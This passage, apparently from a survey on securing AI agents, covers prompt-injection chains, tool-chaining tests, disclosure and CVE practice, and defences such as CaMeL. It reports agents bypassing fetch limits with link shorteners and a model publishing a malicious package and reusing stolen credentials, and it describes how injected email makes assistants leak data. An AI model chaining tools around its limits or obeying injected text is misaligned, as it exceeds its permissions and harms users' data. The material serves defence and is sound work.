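Even knowing where an address came from isn't always enough to judge a tool call. If the user asks the assistant to send the statement to "the accountant who wrote this morning", the assistant should take the address from an email. The auditor then also needs the user's request to check whether it allowed the assistant to use an address from that email.

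### Chains without an attacker

An agent can also assemble a harmful sequence by itself because a shortcut helps it finish its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action, all with minimal effects on the outside world. In some cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Shortening a link and fetching a page are each harmless, but together they bypassed the limits.

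The worst of the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic reviewed involved a much longer chain. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. It found a disposable email service, registered an account with PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Opening an email account and registering with PyPI would look innocent in most logs. However, the model had instructions to carry out an attack and lacked the safeguards that released models have, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

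The right repair depends on the cause. A filter that removes hostile emails won't stop an agent that finds its own way around a limit. Rerunning the case with and without the suspicious text helps show whether an attacker was involved.

Anthropic did something similar by restarting its models at chosen points in the incidents and editing the evidence they saw. Adding clues that the attack was unauthorised made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

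*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) proposes checking whether each action traces back to the user's request or to other information the agent has received. An account number that the model made up traces back to neither, which suggests an error by the agent rather than an attack. But this check would miss some chains of tool calls that the agent assembles itself. For example, the agent may use a shortened link to evade a restriction, even though the link traces back to an address the user supplied.

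In other cases the attacker is the user, who leads the agent through a series of innocent-looking requests. *STAC* (2025) showed that tool calls that each look harmless can together do clear harm. A company that runs an agent for the public has to look for such chains. They are less of a concern for a private email assistant, because its user has little reason to attack their own mailbox.

### Searching the code for possible chains

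An agent with 50 tools has 2,450 ordered pairs of different tools and 117,600 ordered triples, and most of them make no sense as a task. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, describe a program that narrows the search by starting at the sink and working backwards:

1. It scans the code of every tool for five kinds of risky operation: running a system command, running program code, making a network request, querying a database and filling in a template. A tool counts as a sink only if its inputs can affect that operation.
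2. It looks for tools that could supply those inputs. It links two tools if the output of one fits an input of the other, as when a search tool returns a web address and a download tool accepts one. It also links them if one can save something, such as a file, that the other can later read or run.
3. A language model discards chains that no realistic task would use.
4. The program writes a user request meant to make the agent follow the chain, and revises the request until the agent does so five times in a row.
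5. It introduces a test input through the user's request or through outside content, and checks for an unsafe result at the sink.

For example, an agent that has to fix a bug might search the web for a patch, download one, save it as a file and run it. Each step is sensible, but together they let a stranger's web page run code on the user's machine.

Wu and colleagues applied the program to 20 popular open-source agent applications, which had 998 tools between them and ran on GPT-5.1. It found 199 sinks and 2,388 candidate chains, and wrote reliable requests for 2,213 of the chains. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications. Of these, 302 needed more than one tool, so testing each tool by itself would have found only 63. The program took an average of 3.4 hours per application.

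The researchers checked 200 of the candidate chains by hand for false alarms. In 183 of them (91.5%), every link matched a real flow of data between tools. That is a good result for a first filter, but it does not confirm that the chains are vulnerabilities. The researchers also did not estimate how many real chains the program missed, so finding no chains would not show that an application is safe.

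Of the 365 vulnerabilities, a malicious user caused 225 and outside content caused the other 140. Only the second group fits the email case. There were more vulnerabilities than sinks, so some must share a sink, and one repair there may close several at once.

The requests were also specially written. In a sample of 200 chains, agents followed the intended chain in only 27% of runs with the program's first request, but in 95% with the revised request. The study therefore shows what an agent can do when given the right request, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would set off these chains.

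A model's refusals can hide a flaw during testing. In a sample of confirmed vulnerabilities, the original test input triggered the flaw in 18% of trials. When it failed, the model had often refused the input or weakened it. Varied inputs triggered the flaw in 89% of trials, though a high figure was expected because the sample contained only flaws that the testing program had already triggered. Still, a tester who stopped at the first refusal would have missed many of them.

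The most important limit for the email assistant is that the list of risky operations covers old types of code fault and doesn't include sending mail. The program could find a chain in which an email leads the assistant to run a command, but it isn't designed to detect a valid message going to the wrong person. A team would have to add its own sinks to the list, based on what its product must not do.

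### Attacks spread over a long task

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on attacks that unfold over many turns and adjust to the agent's responses. The benchmark has 644 test cases in 28 simulated settings. The user is the attacker in two of its five types of attack, and in the other three the attacker plants text in what the agent reads or remembers.

The attack success rate, averaged over the five types, ranged from 29% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 82% for Qwen-3. The paper gives an overall rate of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but its five rates for that model average 60%. The researchers also compared their gradual injections with an older attack that places a single message where the agent will come across it. The last column below shows the separate test in which a user leads the agent through a chain of harmless-looking calls.

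| Model | Single injected message | Gradual injection | Tool chaining by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 95.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.3% |

GPT-5.1 would have looked nearly immune in a test with only single messages, but gradual injection succeeded against it about one time in five. Claude resisted both kinds of injection. The last column shows that a model can be very good at ignoring injected text and still carry out a harmful chain when its user requests the steps one by one, though it does not measure prompt injection by outsiders. Newer models may well have different rates.

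Jiang and colleagues got mixed results when they tested defences designed for single attacks against long ones, though they conclude that such defences carry over poorly. Repeating the user's request at every turn didn't protect Qwen-3 against gradual injection, and the attack's success rate went from 93% to 95%. A classifier that looks for instructions in retrieved text cut the same rate to 7%. Against tool chaining, a safety reminder in Claude's system prompt reduced the success rate only from 73% to 58%. A team can't assume that a defence that works on single messages will also work on chains, though some may.

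### Tracing data through a run

Searching code reveals which chains of tool calls are possible, but to find out what happened in a particular run, an auditor has to reconstruct where the data went. Tools for ordinary software do this by marking untrusted data and following the mark from one memory location to the next. This tracking fails when the data passes through a language model, because the model can summarise a hostile email or act on it without copying a word.

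Cai and colleagues' system, NeuroTaint, analyses the log after a run has finished. It first builds a graph of how content moved between tools and in and out of memory. For each sink, it then compares the inputs with earlier untrusted content, looking for similar meaning as well as identical words. If it finds no match, it assesses whether the agent would still have made the call with the untrusted content removed or replaced.

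The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content was supposed to influence the sink in half of them. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms. An earlier system called FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, mainly because it treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of influence. Most of NeuroTaint's misses came after the model had reworded the content several times or retrieved it from memory. Its false alarms tended to occur when the agent's output was merely on the same topic as the untrusted text.

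These results are encouraging, though the same researchers designed both the system and the test. An alarm also shows only that content had an influence, so someone still has to decide whether that influence was legitimate.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) collects the information during the run so that it can block suspicious calls. It adds fields to each tool call in which the model must state the source of every input, then removes them before the tool runs. This directly answers the question about the email recipient. But the model fills in the fields, and if it has mistaken a stranger's text for its user's, it may record the wrong source. Software that labels data as each tool returns it avoids this problem, at least until the model rewords the data.

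Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing and related subjects. They found no benchmark that tests the whole trail from original evidence to final action, and few systems reported to protect the trace from being altered afterwards. They do not claim the survey is exhaustive, but a team should probably expect to combine several partial methods.

### What to record about a chain

A useful record lets another engineer understand the chain, repeat it and later check whether a fix has broken it. It should contain:

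- The tools involved and their versions, along with the version of the model, the system prompt and the descriptions of the tools. A change to any of these can alter which calls the agent makes.
- The permissions the agent had at the time. For the email assistant, these include the mailboxes it could read, the addresses it could write to and any actions that needed the user's approval.
- The calls in order, each with its inputs, its result and any error. The record should include calls that seem irrelevant and anything the agent saved to memory or retrieved from it, since the hostile text may have arrived in an earlier session.
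- The origin of each input. In the email case, the recipient came from the hostile message and the attachment from the second call. The record should also say how the team knows this, because a label added by software is better evidence than the model's own account.
- The final effect, such as which statement left the mailbox, where it went and whether anybody can undo the damage. The assistant's last answer belongs here too, as it shows whether the user had any chance of noticing.

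The record also needs the user's original request and the number of attempts and successes. Without the request, nobody can tell whether the third call was theft or something the user wanted done for the accountant.

Such a record often contains someone's private mail. Before sending it to another team or adding it to a shared database, an engineer can repeat the run with an invented inbox. If the harmful call still appears, the engineer can share the new record instead.

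## Reporting, classifying and tracking what has been found

Suppose an outside researcher has made the email assistant send a stranger a bank statement from an invented inbox, and has a full record of the tool calls. The researcher needs somebody at the company to accept the report. The company must then check the report, compare it with known problems and track it until a fix is in place.

### Where a finder can send a report

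Piao and colleagues looked at what a researcher in this position would find. They took 264 companies from the product lists that Gartner, a market analyst, publishes in nine AI categories. For each one, they searched the company's website, the main bug bounty platforms and security.txt, a standard file listing a website's security contacts. They read the 168 policies they found and, where a policy mentioned AI, compared it with archived versions.

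Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel, not even an email address. Another 40% paid for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 companies (8%) gave only a contact address. Data science platforms were the most likely to lack a channel, at 68%, compared with 8% of model providers.

Only 48 companies, or 18% of the 264, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The percentages for particular types of flaw have a much smaller base, because the researchers counted each time one of these policies put a type in or out of scope:

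| Type of flaw | Mentions | In scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken security goal, such as unauthorised access to data | 32 | 29 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

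The 71% for prompt injection is therefore ten mentions out of 14. Even if each of the ten came from a different company, fewer than 4% of the 264 companies explicitly invited such reports. Others may accept them under general terms. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had patched a flaw that let an injection run code, although its policy did not mention AI.

It is sensible to start a report with the harm. "The assistant sent a customer's bank statement to a stranger" belongs in the top row of the table and "I injected a prompt" in the third, though both may describe the same event. When companies explained why they excluded a type of AI flaw, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said that the model was behaving as expected, and five said that such problems were hard to reproduce. A finder can address most of these objections in advance by stating what left the mailbox, which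 rule that broke, and how many attempts succeeded.

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 companies into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 companies, 17%).** These say how they handle AI reports. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage reports and offer guidance. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to their ordinary policy, and eight send AI reports to a separate, unpaid channel.
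- **Silent (115 companies, 44%).** These have a way to report flaws but have not updated their policies to cover AI.
- **Restrictive (103 companies, 39%).** Seven of these refuse AI reports, and the other 96 are the companies with no channel.

"Restrictive" is a harsh label for a start-up that has never published an address for reports, and only the seven refusals show a considered position on AI. The findings also date quickly, since the researchers counted 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and August 2025. They list OpenAI among the eight companies with a separate channel, but OpenAI does pay for demonstrated injections that expose user data.

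### Sending one report to several recipients

The company that sells the email assistant may rent its model from another company, and the same hostile email may work on other assistants too, so the finder could easily have to tell four organisations.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security coordinators and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found five problems:

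1. Reporting channels are hard to find. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had them, and few had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC.
2. The systems accept different things and sort them into incompatible categories.
3. They ask for different information. One of OpenAI's forms has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Developers said they need to know the model's version and how the finder reached it, but most forms ask only for the model's name.
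4. Recipients seldom pass reports on. Eight of the 12 systems had some process for sharing, but the researchers found little evidence that developers tell their competitors about a flaw they may have in common.
5. Few systems give guidance on evidence that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children.

FLARE-AI is an open-source form for reporting flaws in AI systems. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine whether the case is classified as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which questions come next.

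The form requires six fields: the reporter's identity, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the date. A longer version has up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, evidence files, plans for publication and session identifiers that help a developer find the right logs.

The software then produces a machine-readable file and suggests recipients based on the affected system and the type of flaw. The reporter chooses among them, and the software sends the file by email or directly to the recipient's system. A reporter who prefers to send the file themselves can download it, and by default the service keeps no copy.

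For the email assistant, the researcher would answer no, yes and no, which makes the case a vulnerability. The suggested recipients might include the assistant's developer, the model's developer and CERT/CC. Each can check its own part without waiting for the others.

Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found, and their comments led to changes. Nobody has yet measured whether the form gets flaws fixed sooner. It also requires rather little information for prompt injection. Steps to reproduce and statistical results are both optional, so a recipient may get a report of an attack that works half the time without being told that reproducing it may take more than one try. Sending a report more widely also means more people learn of an attack before it is fixed, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that centralised information about flaws could attract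 attackers.

### Google's internal catalogue

A company that receives reports from several directions needs one place to put them. In April 2026 Google described its own arrangement for Workspace, its suite of email and office software. According to Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, four sources feed a central catalogue: human red teams, automated red teams, Google's reward programme for outside researchers, and attacks that other people have published. Staff then take each new vulnerability through four steps:

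1. **Reproduce it.** An attack published against another company's assistant may do nothing to Google's. For the email assistant, this means rerunning the saved request and inbox enough times to estimate a success rate.
2. **Check for duplicates.** An automated red team can produce hundreds of variations on one idea overnight, and an outside researcher may report the same idea the next day.
3. **Map it to an attack technique and a type of impact.** In the email case, the technique is an instruction hidden in a message and the impact is data theft. An engineer can search by technique to see which other attacks a new filter ought to stop, and by impact to decide what needs attention first.
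4. **Assign it to an owner.** The team responsible for mail, the team that sets tool permissions and the team that trains the model could each reasonably expect one of the others to take the case.

Google also uses a program to generate variants of each attack in the catalogue, then trains and tests its defences on them. An entry therefore stays useful after the attack has been addressed, unlike the entry for an ordinary software flaw, which is mainly a record of work to be done.

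Gavish gives neither the number of entries nor a rule for recognising duplicates. A smaller company could follow the same four steps with an ordinary issue tracker if it added fields for the model version, the number of attempts and successes, and the date of the last retest. An entry that allows only "open" or "fixed" can't show that an attack's success rate has fallen from 50% to 1%.

Catalogues should include the flaws a company finds itself. At a July forum on using AI to find software flaws, Ken Williams of Broadcom described organisations that discover a flaw internally and then receive an outside report of the same flaw months later (CVE Program, 2026). If they didn't record it the first time, they have to investigate it again.

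### Which AI flaws get a public number?

Customers and other companies rely on public identifiers, so an internal catalogue does not help them. The current CVE rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability broadly enough to cover prompt injection. The definition includes conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". An assistant that sends a bank statement to a stranger, for example, violates an implicit policy.

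But another rule excludes many reports that researchers might want to file. Under this rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not count as a vulnerability unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A filter that looks for hostile text is surely imperfect in this sense, so a researcher who shows only that a reworded email gets past it has not found a vulnerability under the rules. If the email then makes the assistant send private mail, the case can qualify because it has a security impact.

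More specific guidance has been slow to arrive. In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook from its AI working group, meant to clarify when flaws such as prompt injection should get CVE numbers. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model should get a CVE number only if it failed at its intended function in a way that broke a security property, and if the problem is specific enough to that model for a number to help users fix it. NVIDIA thinks models almost never meet either condition. In its view, a model that responds to hostile text is calculating its output as usual, and the application around it should have controlled who could reach the model or what it could do. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model that somebody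 deliberately poisoned during training so that it misbehaves on a hidden trigger, because users can identify the bad file and replace it.

NVIDIA's point about usefulness is strong, because "this model is open to prompt injection" is true of every model and gives users nothing to act on. However, developers now train their models to resist injection, and some models resist it much better than others. If a new version were far worse than the last, the problem would be specific to that version, and users could avoid it by going back to the previous one. Under NVIDIA's rule, the vendor of every affected application would have to report the problem separately.

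Companies differ on whether they assign CVE numbers to flaws in hosted services. OpenAI (2025) says it will generally assign them to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers. Its policy also excludes jailbreaks and other safety problems in model behaviour. A flaw in an email assistant that ran entirely on OpenAI's servers would therefore usually get no number, even if an attacker had used it to steal mail. One reason is that customers have no update to install. Other companies do publish numbers for hosted products, so the absence of a CVE record is very weak evidence that an assistant has had no serious flaws.

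### EchoLeak

The best-known number of this kind is CVE-2025-32711, which Microsoft published in June 2025 for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for email and office documents. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and named it EchoLeak.

The attack resembled the one on the email assistant, except that it needed no tool for sending mail. An attacker sent the victim a message containing instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve that message, Copilot could put private information into the web address of an image. The victim's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker without the victim having to click anything.

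The attack worked only because several defences failed. A classifier meant to detect injections missed the message, the code that removed outside links missed one way of writing them, and a restriction on where images could come from allowed a route through Microsoft's own services. Microsoft fixed the problem on its servers, so customers did not need to do anything.

The public record names the product, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and describes it in one sentence as an AI command injection that lets an attacker obtain information over a network. This is enough for two security teams to be sure they are discussing the same flaw, and for a customer to ask Microsoft about it.

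The sentence does not give an engineer enough information to check the fix. It omits the chain of failures, which of them Microsoft repaired, the version of the model, and how often the attack worked. It also leaves open whether a differently worded message could still make Copilot attempt the theft and fail only at the last step. That would be a reasonable outcome, but the product's safety would then depend on the rules for links and images, and a later change to those rules could make the theft possible again.

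The case also shows how hard it is to count the flaws in an attack chain. Under the current CVE rules, the missed classification would probably not be a vulnerability, because such detection is inherently imperfect. The error in the link-removing code looks much more like one. An engineer could fix the link code and the image restriction separately, which favours assigning two CVE numbers, but the attacker needed both to fail to steal anything. The rules treat conditions as one vulnerability when one occurs only because of another, which does not quite describe this case. At the July forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys asked for CVE data to describe such attack paths better.

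### Types of weakness and severity scores

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogue added an entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, in November 2024. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that means the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's instructions. The catalogue classifies the entry as a subtype of command injection, but David C argues that prompt injection should not be confused with that family of flaws.

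This parentage affects the entry's advice. Its main remedy, which it rates as highly effective, is to clean the input so that it contains nothing misleading or dangerous. That rating is fair for one of its examples, in which a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two catalogue entries. The repair is to accept only properly formed entry numbers, which leaves an attacker no room to write instructions. The same check would not work on an email, because an email may legitimately contain almost any sentence. The entry's advice to run the same test several times, and to test again whenever the model changes, suits the problem better.

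The entry also fits the email assistant less well than one might expect. Under its guidance, a different number may be more appropriate for a jailbreak, or when a prompt includes third-party material that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Someone who follows this guidance strictly could leave the most important kind of prompt injection out of the category where most people would look for it.

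By early December 2026, 32 CVE records referred to the Common Weakness Enumeration entry *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, according to a copy of the entry that lists them. At least one looks like a mistake, since it concerns how an IBM operating system calls a program library and doesn't mention a language model. The Claude Code flaw, which an attacker reached through injected text, is listed under other weakness types. The count is therefore a poor estimate of how many prompt injection flaws have become public.

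In November 2026 Amazon published an unusually informative record, CVE-2026-136267, for Kiro Web, a hosted programming environment. An agent could repeat an attacker's content back to its user, and Kiro Web's faulty handling of that content could then let the attacker run commands in the user's environment. Amazon classified the vulnerability as both prompt injection and operating-system command injection, which fits its two faults. It also named five models with which the attack might work, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Because Kiro Web is hosted, Amazon gave the affected versions as a range of dates, from 18 May to 30 October. An older record from GitLab, which CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre, also displays, has ordinary version numbers because many customers run GitLab's software on their own machines.

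The words "such as" come before the list of models, so customers have to guess which others belong on it. Still, researchers can see from the list that the choice of model matters, and no model gets a CVE number of its own. That seems a good compromise between NVIDIA's position and testers' needs.

Severity scores for these cases mainly reflect what the attacker gains. Amazon's flaw scores 8.8 under CVSS 3.1 because it lets a stranger run commands. A prompt injection in REMS, a monitoring product from OpsTree, scores 4.3 because an attacker needs an account and gets only the assistant's hidden instructions.

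Under the newer version 4.0, the same two flaws score 7.5 and 5.3, so the gap between them shrinks from 4.5 points to 2.2. One difference is that version 4.0 has a separate field for whether an attack depends on particular conditions in the target, and Amazon recorded that it does. A team should only compare scores from the same version. Neither version has a field for the attack success rate, so a team has to record that separately. An attack that works one time in fifty may still be urgent if the attacker can send thousands of emails.

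Some vendors have added their own severity scales. Four of the nine companies that Piao and colleagues called active supporters had severity ratings specifically for AI. Microsoft publishes a table for common types of AI flaw, and Google assesses both the probability and the impact of an attack. These scales are probably better for deciding which flaw to fix first, but they are less useful for comparing flaws between companies.

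### Public databases for AI flaws

Several public databases accept cases that CVE would exclude. MITRE ATLAS describes the tactics attackers use against AI systems and collects reports of incidents. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, accepts cases about security, ethics and performance, so it can include a model that is biased as well as one that leaks data. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms that have appeared in the news. All three cover products from any company.

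Reporting systems differ in what they do with a report. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, ATLAS could share reports with others but had no way to publish them, while AVID could publish reports but had no process for coordinating with the companies affected. CERT/CC offered both publication and coordination. CERT/CC and Google's reward programme were the only two of the 12 systems that asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or planned to, which recipients regard as essential for deciding how quickly to act.

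Longpre and colleagues draw on lessons CERT/CC has published from coordinating flaws in machine-learning systems, and on related work, to explain why the ordinary process for coordinating flaws doesn't fully suit these systems. Models have no clear line between an exploited state and a normal one. Users of a hosted service often can't see which version they are using, and once the operator has changed the model, nobody outside can reproduce the original flaw. A finder should therefore save the evidence before reporting.

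Someone who finds a flaw in the email assistant and wants it fixed should still report it to the vendor first, and involve CERT/CC if the flaw affects several vendors. ATLAS and AVID are more useful afterwards, to people who want to know which techniques have worked elsewhere.

### Should finders report every successful injection in private?

OpenAI asks people who find a vulnerability to keep the details private until the company has a fix or a sufficient mitigation. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an essay from the security community, argues that this custom makes little sense for individual prompts.

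The essay assumes that prompt injection can't be fixed. If a vendor blocks one prompt, another will work, often on the same day, so calling the flaw "fixed" gives users a false sense of security. An agent's exposure to attack depends on how much power its designers chose to give it. Users are entitled to know about that choice, and a public demonstration is the clearest way to show them. The essay therefore recommends treating hostile prompts like malware. Defenders share what they know about a new virus as soon as they can, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. The essay would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor can correct.

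The current CVE rules are close to this view in some respects. They exclude general-purpose malicious code and tricks for getting past imperfect detection.

The comparison with malware is weaker in practice, however. Defenders can share a virus's hash, a short code calculated from the file, which identifies copies without giving anyone the virus. Malware authors can get around this by altering the file. Prompts are even easier to alter, because anybody can reword a sentence, so a hash of a hostile email would catch hardly anything. Defenders would instead have to share the text or a good description of it, which could also help attackers.

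The essay's premise also holds for prompt injection as a whole, but not for each way of using it to do harm. Microsoft could not make Copilot immune to hostile messages, but it could stop the theft that EchoLeak demonstrated. If the researchers had published their message before Microsoft stopped the theft, customers would have been exposed with no way to protect themselves.

How a finder should disclose a new prompt therefore depends on what it shows. If it opens a route to harm that the vendor can close, the finder should report it privately and allow time for a repair. If it is only another wording that makes a chatbot break its developer's rules, and it affects nobody else, a private report with an embargo achieves little. Other prompts fall between these cases because they get past a known defence and cause real harm, but by a route the vendor has already decided to tolerate. The essay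 is most persuasive about these prompts, because the vendor has no repair coming and customers need to know about them when deciding what to connect to the assistant. A description of the harm, the permissions involved and the success rate would be enough for customers, without the working prompt.

### When are two prompts the same vulnerability?

The Gray Swan competition produced 8,648 successful attacks, all of which would need tracking if each counted as a separate vulnerability. Counting each combination of scenario and model once gives at most 533 vulnerabilities (41 scenarios × 13 models), and counting each scenario once gives at most 41. All three counts are defensible, so a claim that a company has "found 500 prompt injection vulnerabilities" means little unless the company also explains how it counted them.

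The CVE test of whether somebody could fix each flaw independently can still help, but for prompt injection the answer depends on which fix the team has in mind. Suppose the company decides to block the email assistant from writing to unknown addresses, and then receives five more reports:

| New report | Does the block stop it? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A reworded email causes the same theft | Yes | Add it to the existing entry as another test |
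| A calendar invitation causes the same theft | Yes | Add it to the existing entry and note the new carrier |
| An email makes the assistant delete appointments | No | Open a new entry |
| An email makes the assistant leak a statement through an image's web address | No | Open a new entry |
| The original email works on another company's assistant that uses the same model | No, because the block exists in only one product | Tell the other company, which should open its own entry |

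If the company had instead filtered incoming email, the calendar invitation would need a separate repair because the filter would not check it, and the same two reports would count as two flaws. If the company retrained the model, it would not know which of the five reports the training had resolved until it tested the model.

This makes it risky to decide whether a report is a duplicate as soon as it arrives. A team can start by grouping reports that share a product, an entry point and a harmful action, then merge or split the groups once it has chosen a fix. A difference in wording alone is a poor reason for a separate entry. But the team should keep every wording that worked, even in reports it marks as duplicates, because a fix that stops one may miss another. Ordinary bug trackers encourage people to close duplicates and forget them, which would discard some of the best test material.

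The same approach helps when an attack returns after a fix. If new wording causes the same theft by the same route, the team should normally reopen the original entry. If the team instead opened a new entry each time and closed it after a small repair, it would have a long list of solved cases even though the assistant was still sending bank statements to strangers.

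## Fixes around the model: permissions, tool rules and filters

A company that can't retrain the model behind its email assistant can still change the tools the assistant has, the rules for using them and the text that reaches the model. Some of these fixes give stronger guarantees than others. Removing the tool that sends mail ensures that no hostile message can make the assistant send any, while a filter stops only the hostile messages it detects.

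### Taking away a tool or a permission

David C tells developers to judge each tool by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to it. He prioritises deterministic safeguards (ordinary code that applies the same rule every time) over trying to keep hostile text away from the model.

The most reliable safeguard is to remove the tool, and users lose nothing if the assistant is sold only to summarise mail. But this rules out only attacks that use that tool. A hostile message could still distort the summary, or leak data through the web address of an image, as in EchoLeak.

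Telling the model in its system prompt not to use a tool is much weaker than blocking the tool, because the model may disregard the instruction. The block has to be in the software that runs the tool calls, or beneath it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes an experiment that puts the block in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The model receives a description of every tool, but the kernel lets the agent use only the tools it holds permissions for.

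Many assistants need powerful tools for some requests and not for others. David C recommends giving a model only a party's privileges while it processes that party's content, a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, a stranger who emails the user can't search the user's mailbox or send mail in the user's name, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either after reading the stranger's message. To enforce this, the application has to record who wrote each piece of text and switch tools off accordingly.

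In the bank statement case, this rule would have stopped the theft at the second call, when the assistant searched the mailbox. It would also stop the assistant from finding an invoice that a new supplier has asked about, because that task involves reading the supplier's email and then searching the mailbox.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a looser rule, proposed by Tim Kellogg, that allows an agent at most two of three risky properties: reading untrusted input, reaching sensitive systems, and being able to change things or send data out. The email assistant has all three, so its developer would have to remove one. Red Hat warns that the rule depends on correct labels, and that attackers may find a way to tamper with a previously trustworthy source.

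### Designs that fix the plan first

A developer who can't remove a tool can try to stop untrusted text from controlling when the agent uses it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that untrusted input, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their six patterns makes the agent less general.

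| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside content | Change the inputs to those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the hostile document itself misjudged |
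| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text and returns values that the privileged model can't read | Corrupt those values |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Corrupt the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its final answer | Influence the choice of action, but not the wording of the answer |

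Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply plan-then-execute, code-then-execute and the dual LLM pattern to an email and calendar assistant. They expect the assistant to remain almost as useful, because the right sequence of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger's email contains. If the user asks for a summary of unread mail, the plan includes a call to fetch the mail but none to send any, so a hostile message can't make the assistant email the user's data to an attacker.

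The protection is weaker when the user's own request involves sending something. Suppose the user asks the assistant to answer an email that the attacker wrote. The plan legitimately includes searching the mailbox and sending a reply to the attacker. Hostile text in the email can't add a tool call, but it may influence what the assistant searches for and what it puts in the reply.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tries to protect the inputs to tool calls as well as the plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

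1. The privileged model receives the user's request, but no untrusted content. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as a variable. The privileged model never reads it.
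4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a bank statement to "the accountant who wrote this morning". The program finds the message, extracts the address, fetches the statement and sends it. A hostile email can't add another recipient, because the program has no step for that. But if the attacker also wrote this morning, posing as the accountant, the quarantined model might extract the attacker's address. The policy would then have to block the tool call that sends the statement, on the grounds that the attacker is not on the list of people allowed to read it.

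*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the protection from the first three steps control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the plan the program takes, but it can't add a new branch.

They measured the drawbacks with AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. They divided its tools among several agents, with one agent assigning the work, and ran 97 harmless tasks. They then added attacks, making 949 attempts for each combination of model and design. "Multi-CaMeL" in the table is their own extension.

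| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL | Attack success rate without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% |
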